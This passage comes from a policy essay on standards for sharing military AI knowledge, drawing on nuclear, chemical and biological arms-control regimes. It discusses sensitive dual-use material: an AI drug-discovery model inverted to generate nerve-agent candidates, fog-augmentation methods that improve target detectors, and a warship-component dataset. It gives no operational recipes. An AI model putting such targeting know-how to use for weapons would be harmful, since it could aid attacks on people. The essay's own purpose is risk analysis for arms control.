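The warning would still reveal that an American model could break into such a system, and a company might object to its government telling a rival this. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a spy agency caught breaking in could send the same message. They would have more reason to believe it if the two sides had already used the channel for minor incidents and those warnings had proved accurate.

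## What nuclear, chemical and biological controls show about peaceful assistance

Unlike an incident warning, peaceful assistance usually can't leave out all technical content, because the recipient wants the technology. Diplomats faced this difficulty in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each treaty bans a weapon and also calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful use.

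The bans give an official grounds to refuse any request that would bring a state closer to a weapon it has promised never to have. Most military AI is lawful, so an official asked for a howitzer detector has no such promise to cite.

### The nuclear bargain and its inspectors

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it. Members without nuclear weapons also got a promise of good-faith talks on disarmament in return for accepting a lower status than the five recognised nuclear powers.

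The treaty doesn't forbid any particular peaceful activity, even enrichment and reprocessing, the two that can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium with only a few per cent of this isotope and a practical warhead needs at least 80%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Most members think they may do either as long as they declare it, though Acton notes that the United States takes a narrower view.

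The treaty therefore relies on safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. Inspectors measure a sample, check what has entered and left each plant, and compare the totals. The method works because, outside a reactor, the mass of each isotope stays the same. The uranium-235 that goes into an enrichment plant must equal the amount that comes out in the product and the waste, so a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted material. The agency looks for losses of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it considers roughly enough for a bomb. Critics think a beginner could build one with less.

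Safeguards can't physically stop a government from taking the material. Acton likens them to a burglar alarm, which deters only if someone responds to it. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites that states declared, so they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to other places. By 2014 it was in force in 118 of the treaty's 184 non-nuclear members.

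Inspectors found enough evidence for formal rulings against North Korea, Iran and Syria, although all three countries obstructed their work. The ruling against North Korea came in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test, so inspections gave early warning but the response failed. Acton argues that safeguards played an important part in making nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than nuclear technology. That seems right, but nobody can observe how many states would have built weapons without safeguards.

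Exporting countries added their own lists of sensitive items. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear device, which it had made using a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have required most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any they built themselves. In 2008 the group exempted India from this requirement, although India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT.

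Fuhrmann (2008), in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that suppliers of civilian nuclear technology mostly helped their allies and their enemies' enemies. States pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive the technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely. This is the reverse of what Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was supposed to achieve. A standard for sharing AI could fail in the same way if governments used it mainly to reward friends.

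Officials can also fail to assess proliferation risk at all. In 2009 GE Hitachi applied to build a plant in the United States that would enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might make a secret plant smaller and harder to find. The nuclear regulator checked how the company would protect classified information but left the wider risk of proliferation to the rest of the government, which ignored it. Acton reports that the only study of that risk by anyone who knew the process in detail was the company's own. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The regulator granted the licence in 2012.

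### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Several political scientists have tested whether peaceful nuclear assistance leads to weapons, but they counted different kinds of help. Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, covering everything from training scientists to building reactors. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked only at "sensitive" assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapon-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors instead of agreements.

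Fuhrmann and Kroenig both estimated hazards, meaning the chance in a given year that a state starts a weapons programme, or acquires a weapon, if it has not already done so. Both adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries and other influences.

| Study | What it counted | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Each additional cooperation agreement | Starting a weapons programme | Hazard up 11% to 12% |
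| Fuhrmann | Each additional cooperation agreement | Acquiring a weapon | Hazard up 8% to 12% |
| Kroenig | Any sensitive assistance | Acquiring a weapon | Hazard up 711%, or 338% among states that already had a weapons programme |
| Miller | A power reactor running or under construction | Starting a weapons programme | Odds up 40% after adjusting for wealth and industry, but not distinguishable from zero |

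These are increases in a very small risk. In Miller's data from 1954 to 2000, a typical state had about a one in 400 chance of starting a weapons programme in any year. One more agreement would raise that to about one in 370.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the technical help the IAEA gives its members. Much of that help is for medicine and farming, but some concerns the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving fuel-cycle help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The result is awkward for the agency because it also inspects the states it helps.

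Fuhrmann's estimate of 11% per agreement depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, each agreement raises the hazard of starting a weapons programme by less than 2%. The estimate is also implausible for countries with many agreements. Luxembourg had 63, which at a compounded 11% each would have made it about 700 times as likely to start a programme as an otherwise identical country with none. Each additional agreement probably has a smaller effect, or many agreements involve very little help.

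Kroenig's estimate is larger but rests on few cases. Only three of the twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired weapons by 2000, and North Korea did so later. The published figures imply a margin of error from about double the hazard to 28 times. But the result held when Kroenig removed each of those three countries in turn, and Israel's history supports it. In 1958 Israel had little more than a small research reactor. France then built it a much larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, and supplied a weapon design. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

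Miller disputes that civilian energy programmes carry a similar danger. In seven of nine statistical models, power reactors were negatively associated with the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but no model showed a clear effect in either direction. Twenty-eight countries ran or started building power reactors without ever pursuing nuclear weapons.

Miller offers two political explanations. A power programme involves foreign contracts, visible buildings and safeguards, which help intelligence agencies notice a weapons project alongside it. It also makes sanctions more painful, because 31 countries have nuclear power but only twelve make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A secret programme avoids both problems. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq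 then acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

However, Miller's statistics can't rule out a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. The figures imply that only one of about fifteen weapons programmes began in a country with a working power reactor, Argentina, and about four in countries that had a reactor working or under construction. With so few cases, how one country is coded can change the result. The near-significant link in the simplest model disappears when Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, is left out.

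Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They may have gained trained engineers without the large, fuel-intensive plant that Miller considers a restraint. If so, training could be riskier than a power station, even though it looks less dangerous. Kroenig disagrees about ordinary help. At an event described by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), he argued that assistance with a light water reactor is less of a threat than sensitive assistance.

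Other critics doubt that foreign help matters so much. Scott Kemp has shown that a country with fairly modest skills can develop centrifuges by itself, and that most countries that did so went undetected. Alexander Montgomery argues that recipients of nuclear help still struggle to build weapons if they lack tacit knowledge from long experience, and that the help can even set a programme back.

### Why the studies can't settle it

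The hardest problem for all these studies is selection, because states that want weapons may seek more aid. Suppose ten governments secretly want a bomb and sign twenty agreements each, while ninety others want only electricity and sign five each. Even if nobody learned anything useful from the agreements, the countries with the most agreements would be the most likely to start weapons programmes. Suppliers worsen this problem when they favour partners with powerful enemies, since those partners also have the strongest reasons to want a bomb.

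Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by estimating two equations together, one for the number of agreements and one for the pursuit of weapons, and the link remained. The technique needs variables that affect a country's agreements but don't directly affect its decision about weapons. The price of oil may be one, but Fuhrmann also used rivalry with a superpower and existing nuclear expertise, and both could easily affect that decision directly.

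Kroenig instead matched recipients of sensitive help with similar countries that had received none, and the estimated effect rose above 1,200%. Matching can account for differences that a researcher can measure, such as wealth and rivalries, but not for secret intentions. The bias may also run the other way for ordinary assistance because, as Miller argues, a government that wants to hide its plans may avoid civilian projects that attract attention.

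The studies and case histories give suppliers good reason to treat enrichment and reprocessing much more strictly than other nuclear assistance, but they are a poor guide to whether training one more reactor engineer is dangerous. Suppliers can use a single list of sensitive items for every customer because making fissile material is the hardest step for nearly any state that wants a bomb. With AI, the hardest step depends on the recipient, because some armies lack labelled images and others lack engineers.

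AI also has no close counterpart to nuclear material. Someone can copy weights or data without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A model's purpose is also harder to measure than the enrichment of uranium.

Computing power is somewhat like nuclear material, because advanced chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so inspectors could in principle count them. But a count would measure how much computing a country can do and give little evidence of what the computing is for. The same chips can train a weather model or a targeting model without any physical change. Adapting a small detection model for military use also takes so little computing that a state could declare every advanced chip it owned and still do the work on an ordinary office computer.

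### A chemical ban on purposes

Chemists use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons for ordinary work, so a ban on the substances would have shut down much of industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead bans chemicals according to their purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack.

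Thiodiglycol shows how the rule works. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. A printing-ink company may buy several tonnes. If an army with no ink factory bought the same amount, the quantity would be evidence against it, and an inspector could ask for an explanation without first proving what the army intended.

The criterion also covers unlisted substances. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that was not on the convention's lists but was already illegal as a weapon. Members added such agents to the lists the following year. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, showed how quickly a list could become outdated. They reversed the scoring of an AI model that their company used to find medicines, so that it favoured toxicity. In under six hours,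 it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones that it predicted to be more poisonous. The researchers made none of them. Under the criterion, making any of these molecules for use as a weapon would break the ban, even if the molecule was new.

Lists still matter for deciding where inspectors go. The strictest list covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and each state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Thiodiglycol is on the middle list. The loosest list includes phosgene, which factories use in large amounts to make plastics. Companies that handle more than set quantities declare their activities through their governments, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of their plants. Acton considers this the only arrangement directly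 comparable to nuclear safeguards.

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and then attacked its own people with chlorine and sarin, according to international investigators. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because water companies everywhere need it. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the chlorine attacks were plainly illegal, but its routine inspections were not designed to give warning of them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

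Exporting countries have struggled to reconcile the convention's promise of exchange with their own controls. About forty countries coordinate their licensing of sensitive chemicals, biological agents and equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body. States outside it, such as Iran, have long complained that these controls deny them the trade they were promised. Poorer states could make the same complaint about controls on AI.

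Governments could fairly easily adapt the wording of the general purpose criterion for AI. The test of quantity would be harder to apply, because one copy of the damage model's weights is enough for any number of rescue teams or artillery regiments. But if the laboratory keeps the weights and offers hosted access, it can again use quantity as evidence of purpose. A university preparing for earthquakes might send a few thousand pictures of its own cities. If it then requested daily maps of a border where there had been no earthquake, neither the type nor the amount would fit its stated purpose, and the laboratory could ask why before sending more.

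Data can be tested by whether its type fits the stated purpose. Pictures of collapsed roofs fit disaster relief, but thousands of labelled pictures of rocket launchers do not. For computing power, the test would work best on large jobs, because a small company renting a whole data centre would stand out, but someone adapting a small model would not.

Chemical weapons inspectors also benefit from having facilities they can count. A plant that makes tonnes of a chemical needs tanks, pipes and deliveries, which are hard to hide. The data centres used to train the largest AI models are also hard to hide, but the small models that have worked for analysing missile sites and damaged buildings do not need such facilities.

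### Bird flu and the trouble with lists

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme while a member. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Quantities are also less informative in biology, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of a bacterium from one small vial. Governments have therefore put much of their effort into overseeing research at home.

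Dual-use research of concern is life sciences research that is reasonably likely to produce knowledge, products or technology that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The standard example dates from 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for, but the same results might have helped someone start one.

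That December a US advisory board recommended that the two journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Health officials and qualified scientists would have received the full papers privately. This attempt to give research access without a wider transfer of capability failed because nobody could establish a workable system for deciding who should get the details and stopping them from spreading further. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the teams had revised the papers, and both appeared in full within three months.

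The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence, but challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply, because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set the ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds. The case shows that export controls can apply to a paper before publication if the research is judged to be practical rather than basic.

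US officials responded to the controversy with a policy in March 2012 that required special review of federally funded work if it used one of fifteen listed agents and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to transmit. A scientist could check the list in minutes, and reviewers would nearly always agree on whether a virus was on it. But the policy missed dangerous work on other agents. After further controversies, a pause in funding and another review system, the government issued a broader policy in May 2024 that covered many more agents and set separate rules for pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

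The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to stop federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The order set deadlines for new rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new rules issued.

The replacement finally came in July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that it focuses on what the research might lead to instead of on a limited list of pathogens. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that dangerous research now means work that makes an agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily, resist treatment, infect new hosts or defeat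 vaccines. Recreating an extinct agent also counts.

According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the policy bars federal funding for such work, sets up reviews for borderline projects and restricts some research abroad. A funding ban has little effect on a company that pays for its own experiments. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH kept potentially dangerous projects paused until it had settled how to apply the rules, and promised guidance within 120 days, by about late November.

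The new definition should catch a dangerous experiment on an obscure virus that the 2012 list would have missed. But it also requires reviewers to make predictions, and they will disagree about those more often than about whether a virus is on a list. No terrorist is known to have used the bird-flu papers, but that doesn't show the oversight worked, since both papers came out in full. The repeated changes have disrupted research by making laboratories stop and restart work under new rules.

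A list of AI models would go out of date much faster than a list of viruses, because anyone can fine-tune a listed model into an unlisted one in an afternoon, and the two may have very different abilities. The best counterpart to a listed agent is probably a type of data. Labelled, high-resolution pictures of missile launchers or howitzers have few civilian uses, a reviewer can recognise them at a glance, and they are scarce enough for their absence to slow an army down. Listing such data would not keep all of it out of circulation, as Köksal and Alatan showed when they found missile sites in a file that hobbyists had put online. Computing power has no equivalent to the special containment laboratories needed for work on the most dangerous viruses. Those laboratories are few, while an engineer can train a detector almost anywhere.

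Governments could instead write a list of dangerous outcomes for AI, such as a model that reliably finds mobile missile launchers. Biologists have to predict an experiment's outcome in advance because the experiment itself could create a dangerous virus. AI developers can measure a model's capabilities before they share it, using tests of the kind Gupta and Reddie propose. They would also have to test what the model could do after retraining.

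The biological policy hardly deals with AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers, but that the policy doesn't call for banning AI in hazardous projects.

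## What a standard for knowledge-sharing would have to specify

A standard for sharing military AI knowledge could borrow its test of purpose from the Chemical Weapons Convention and its list of dangerous outcomes from the new US policy on biology. It would still have to specify what officials should record about a request, whom they should believe and when they should refuse. Ten elements would cover most of this. A reviewer can observe some of them directly but would have to take others largely on trust.

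| Element | What a reviewer can observe | What the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The files or service, and their test scores | That the provider has described them fully |
| Recipient | Employer, owners, funders, past contracts | That there are no hidden ties |
| Purpose | Whether the type and amount requested fit it | The recipient's intentions |
| Form of access | Whether the recipient gets answers, data or weights | Very little |
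| Marginal risk | Test scores with and without the item | That the test resembles what an army would do |
| Ability to govern the system | Procedures, audits, a shutdown drill | That staff would follow them in a war |
| Safeguards | The logs of a hosted service | That people holding copies don't pass them on |
| Review and appeal | Deadlines, reasons, outcomes | That reviewers apply the criteria evenly |
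| Expiry | The closing of an account | That the recipient deletes its copies |
| Reporting of diversion | The reports that arrive | That the recipient reports what it would rather hide |

### The item, the recipient and the purpose

The standard has to specify exactly what is being shared, because "the damage model" could mean a paper, an account on a hosted service or a file of weights. For weights, the record should give the version, a hash of the file and the model's scores on agreed tests. It should also give the scores after some retraining, since 301 pictures were enough to retrain a small public model to detect missile sites.

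Dataset labels are a useful early clue to whether a model is meant for military use. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI points out that basic learning algorithms have too many uses for export law to treat them as required for a particular weapon, but that a developer's intentions become clearer as people select and label the data. Someone who draws boxes around missile launchers, for example, has already decided that the model should find them. Labels are a much weaker clue for general-purpose models, which learn from material that nobody chose with a weapon in mind.

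The recipient should be a named team, with a list of everyone who can log in. Reviewers should also ask whom the recipient supplies, because a defence ministry with a clean record is a much riskier recipient if it arms a militia across the border. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how skills from wars between states reach armed groups when fighters travel to a conflict zone for training or a government equips a proxy. So far these skills have been conventional, but AI could spread in the same ways.

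*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that AI companies build structured schemes to protect access for groups in allied countries, such as national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders. This would help the groups it covers, but alliance membership would fail as a general test for access because officials in rival alliances would reach opposite decisions about the same hospital.

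The stated purpose should be specific enough to check later, such as "to measure how often the model misses collapsed brick houses in our province" rather than "for research". A vague purpose makes diversion almost impossible to prove, because nearly any use would fit it. Even a precise purpose is only a promise, so the reviewer should also apply the test used in the chemical weapons ban and check whether the type and amount of what is shared fit that purpose.

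### The form of access

The provider should offer the least enabling form of access that serves the purpose, on the scale from queries to full weights. The same principle can apply to data. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine opened its battlefield data in March 2026 to allies training drone software. The collection includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

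A Ukrainian defence ministry official quoted in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* says that developers send their training code to a secure platform and train their models there, but can't copy the footage. Outside firms audit the platform's security every year. The ministry's own *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a similar platform for Ukrainian companies, which must pass a security check to get access.

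This arrangement protects the footage much better than it limits capability. A model trained on the platform retains much of the useful information in the footage, so an ally that took the model off the platform would gain a better weapon without copying any of the footage. Ukraine wants its allies to gain that capability. A provider that wanted to give only research access would also have to keep the trained model on the platform and release only its test scores.

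### Marginal risk

The standard should require a marginal-risk test, which assesses how much risk sharing the knowledge would add compared with the best freely available alternative. This is a more exact version of the Corson panel's condition about other sources. The record should name the alternative and the date so that both sides can repeat the comparison.

Gupta and Reddie would require the exporter to demonstrate that an advanced capability does not materially increase risk. A large company could afford the testing, but for a small university laboratory the requirement would usually amount to a refusal, because few such laboratories have military images to test on. Gupta and Reddie also propose a secure public computing centre for evaluating companies' models. The requirement would be fairer if small laboratories could use the centre without charge.

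### Whether the recipient can govern the system

An army that can't properly test a shared system or switch it off can do serious harm with it, even without diverting it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) therefore proposes that export controls require recipients to have governance capacity before a transfer, citing work by Gisela Luján Andrade on autonomous weapons in Latin America. The proposal is one sentence long and doesn't define how much capacity is enough.

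Other sources suggest what a reviewer could look for. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which covers the US military, lists a risk management plan, independent audits, a fallback or "kill switch", and channels for operators to report problems. SIPRI's study of how states buy military AI (2026) adds that buyers need clear lines of responsibility and their own capacity to test suppliers' claims.

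A drill gives a reviewer better evidence than a written plan. Sahoo proposes a measure that would suit a drill, which divides the change in a system's behaviour after an order by the change the operator intended. In an invented example, a commander tells a surveillance drone to disregard a false target and the drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so the ratio is 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones, but acknowledges that the measures still need calibration on real systems.

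The main objection to the requirement is that poor states have the least governance capacity and most need help building it. Argüello (2026) argues in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that such help should be equitable and non-discriminatory, and should reach every state that military AI will affect, including those that can't build military AI themselves. A supplier could also use the requirement as a pretext for refusing anyone it dislikes.

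Requiring a state to show governance capacity seems defensible if the requirement is stricter for more dangerous items. A state should be able to get a test method or an audit procedure without showing any capacity, because it would use them to build that capacity. It should have to pass a drill before getting weights that could help aim a weapon. But passing is little evidence of its intentions, because a well-run army might do very well in the drill and then use the system to attack its neighbour.

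### Safeguards, appeals and expiry

The basic safeguards are logging, a ban on onward sharing, and a way to withdraw access. A provider that hosts a model can log its use and withdraw access itself, but a provider that hands over the weights depends on the recipient for both. Logs can also be sensitive, because a list of the places an army has searched reveals what interests it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for agreements, designed to protect secrets, on which weights, code, data and logs inspectors may see.

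The ban on onward sharing matters more as the number of recipients grows. If 20 teams each hold a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. One leak can be enough to supply everyone, so a provider that judges each team separately will underestimate the overall risk.

Someone other than the provider should review the more dangerous requests, since a company may want to make the sale or keep a competitor out. Gupta and Reddie want evaluators who are independent of the companies they assess, with researchers and civil society involved alongside government and industry. Refusals should come by a deadline and with reasons, and applicants should be able to appeal to people who did not make the first decision. Officials may be unable to reveal their intelligence, but they can usually say which element of the request failed.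 A university that knows its request failed on the form of access can ask for a hosted account instead of the weights.

Permissions should expire, perhaps after a year, because teams change their staff and funders. Refusals should expire too, because a model that was far ahead of the freely available ones last year may be ordinary now. Expiry works for weights only if the recipient deletes them. Argüello's brief covers secure decommissioning. A recipient could at least show an inspector an empty disk, although that wouldn't rule out a second copy elsewhere.

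Finally, a recipient that discovers a diversion should have to report it quickly, so that the provider can close accounts and warn others. Recipients will hesitate if a report could lead to a lawsuit or end all their access. *Sovereign by necessity?* proposes liability protection for developers that disclose AI-enabled attacks, and a standard could extend this to a university that reports the theft of a model, though it shouldn't protect the people who stole the model.

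### A simple decision rule

These elements don't yet tell the reviewer how to decide. One simple rule is to grant access when

*p* × *H* × *m* < *B*

where *p* is the chance of diversion, *H* is the harm if the recipient gains the full capability, *m* is the share of that harm that this transfer adds, and *B* is the benefit. *H* and *B* must be in the same unit, which could be lives or money.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 1, the harm is 500 and the chance of diversion is 0.01. If the transfer adds a tenth of the harm (*m* = 0.1), the expected harm is 0.01 × 500 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than the benefit, so the reviewer grants access. If it adds half, the expected harm is 2.5 and the reviewer refuses. The decision changes at *m* = 0.2, where the expected harm equals the benefit. A real reviewer would have ranges instead of single figures.

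The hardest number to estimate is *m*, because it depends on what an army would have managed without the transfer, which outsiders never see. A reviewer can roughly estimate *p* from the record of past recipients and *H* from what similar weapons have done.

Test scores can be used to estimate *m*. The best public detector in the trial by Liezenga and colleagues scored 29 on military footage. If an army has the full capability at a score of 80 and harm rises in proportion to the score, civilian weights that raised the army's score from 29 to 33 would have an *m* of 4/80, or 0.05. A set of labelled howitzer pictures that raised it from 29 to 69 would have an *m* of 40/80, or 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer would share the weights and withhold the pictures.

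Both assumptions are shaky. Harm probably doesn't rise steadily with a detector's score, because gunners might ignore a detector that scores 40 and rely on one that scores 60. Liezenga and colleagues treat "reasonable performance" in military operations as an open question. The starting point can also be too low. When they trained one detector further on public pictures from civilian drones, its score on aerial footage rose from 17.5 to 27.1. A reviewer who compared the howitzer pictures with the untrained detector would credit them with a gain that the army could get from public pictures.

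Armies that ask openly for military help have no need to divert anything, so for them *p* should be the chance that they use the capability in a way the provider would have refused to support. The people who benefit are often not the people at risk, so a reviewer in a neighboring country would reasonably choose a higher *H* than one on another continent, even if they agreed on everything else.

### What screening can and can't do

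Reviewers can lower *p* by screening, but diversion is probably rare, so most of the requests that even a good screen flags will be legitimate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests would end in diversion. A screen that catches 90% of them flags 45 and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,950 legitimate requests, that adds about 498, so only 45 of the roughly 543 flagged requests would end in diversion.

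Refusing every flagged applicant would turn away about eleven honest people for each dishonest one. Reviewing each flagged request more closely would be fairer, but at two working days per request, it would take about five people a year.

A flagged request has about an 8% chance of ending in diversion. With the same harm and benefit as before, the expected harm is about 4 for an item with an *m* of 0.1, but only about 0.4 for an item with an *m* of 0.01. Under the decision rule, a flagged applicant could therefore still get a test method or a few restricted queries while the reviewer looked into the rest of the request.

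Reviewers should keep a separate *p* for each kind of item, because people who plan to divert something don't choose it at random. Only 5 of the 9,457 requests that pass are dishonest, so *p* for all of them together is about 0.05%, and with that figure the rule would approve anything, including targeting weights. But if all five were among 100 requests for targeting weights, *p* for that group would be 5%, about a hundred times higher.

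The harm from the five missed requests also depends heavily on the form of access. A provider of hosted access can still notice them in the logs and limit the damage. If the harm would build up evenly over five years, closing the account after three months prevents 95% of it. The request above has an expected harm of 2.5. If the provider catches 80% of diversions at three months and never notices the rest, the expected harm falls to 2.5 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 0.6, and the reviewer can grant hosted access. The provider has to catch at least about 63% of diversions for the decision to change.

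For weights, the expected harm stays at 2.5, because discovering the diversion doesn't recover the file. A standard could therefore accept a quick screen for most hosted access and reserve the expensive reviews for weights. The lower estimate for hosted access doesn't apply when a customer can cheaply copy the model from its answers, as with the damage model. The reviewer should then judge the request as if it were for the weights.

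### A fog test for target recognition

In the first test case, a foreign army asks for a method of testing whether its target detector works in fog. The usual method adds artificial fog to clear pictures. Each pixel becomes

*I* = *J* × e^(−*βd*) + *A* × (1 − e^(−*βd*))

where *J* is the clear pixel, *d* is the distance to the object, *β* is the thickness of the fog and *A* is the fog's own brightness. As *βd* grows, the picture fades to plain grey. The objects stay where they were, so the tester can reuse the original labels.

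In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten thicknesses of fog to pictures of drones seen from the ground. An ordinary detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 in the lightest fog and 0.022 in the thickest. They also trained a second detector on equal numbers of clear and foggy pictures. In moderate fog it scored 0.408, compared with 0.088 for the original, and it lost only 9% of its accuracy in clear air.

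So the test also shows how to build a better detector, and an army that receives it will probably use it that way. The size of the gain is uncertain, because both training and testing used artificial fog. The fog was also crude, since the program that added it had no real distances to work from and put the thickest fog in the middle of each picture.

Reviewers should still grant the request, because anyone can already do this. *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions* (2026) describes a similar procedure for adding fog and rain to drone pictures of vehicles. Kitware, an American company, built a toolkit for the Pentagon that degrades test pictures realistically, and the toolkit is open source, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. If *m* is 0.001, the expected harm is only 0.5 even when *p* is 1.

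The provider should keep its own pictures and failure records private. The Pentagon's toolkit sets a precedent, because Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025) lists tests of the public software on non-public maritime and aerial images. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to share a more accurate fog model based on measurements from a military sensor. The model would make the test more trustworthy, but it has no free equivalent and might reveal the sensor's range.

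### The Zhousidun warship dataset

Zhousidun, named after the Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system, is a set of 608 pictures of warships, mostly American destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Gupta, Walker and colleagues found it in August 2023 on a public website for sharing datasets, and describe it in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024). The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, and they suspect that someone published the set by accident. They could not tell whether its maker was a navy scientist, an academic or a student hoping for a job in defence.

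To test how useful the dataset was, Gupta and colleagues trained a common public detector on 557 of the pictures. It scored 0.926 on the remaining 51, but only 0.45 on a computer-generated destroyer at sea, seen from many angles. On the destroyer, it found only 26% of the radars and launchers, although 87% of its detections were correct. From nearly overhead, as a satellite would see the ship, it found 18%. The researchers doubt that any military would field such a detector, but they think a small number of real pictures could make it powerful.

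If someone had asked a reviewer for permission to publish the dataset, its labels would have been the strongest argument for refusing. Finding whole ships has civilian uses, such as catching illegal fishing, but it is hard to think of a civilian reason to locate a destroyer's missile launchers.

The marginal risk of sharing the dataset, however, is low. The pictures came from news sites, military websites and Google Earth. With one ship per picture and at most four boxes per ship, someone drawing a box every ten seconds could label the whole set in under seven hours. Collecting the pictures would take longer, but any navy could do it. Free radar images are also plentiful. *SARATR-X* (2024) draws on 14 open datasets, including one with 39,729 ship images, though radar images are a poor substitute for photographs for finding a particular part of a ship.

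The reviewer should probably refuse to allow publication of these labels, because their civilian benefit is low. With *p* at 0.01, *H* at 500 and *m* at only 0.01, the expected harm is a small 0.05, but the benefit may be smaller still. A request from researchers who want to assess the threat is different, because their work has a real benefit and they can do it on a secure platform.

Other reviewers might approve publication because they think controlling seven hours of labelling is a waste of effort. Their argument would be reasonable for navies, but an armed group with a few drones and no analysts might gain more. The researchers who studied the dataset seem to have judged the risk low, since they published their code and the trained detector's weights.

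### An interpretability tool

A foreign defence ministry might ask for a tool that shows why its detector reached a decision. Kitware's second toolkit for the Pentagon, also open source, includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model. A legal reviewer could use one to discover that a detector recognises howitzers by the tracks they leave in snow, and would therefore also identify tractors as targets.

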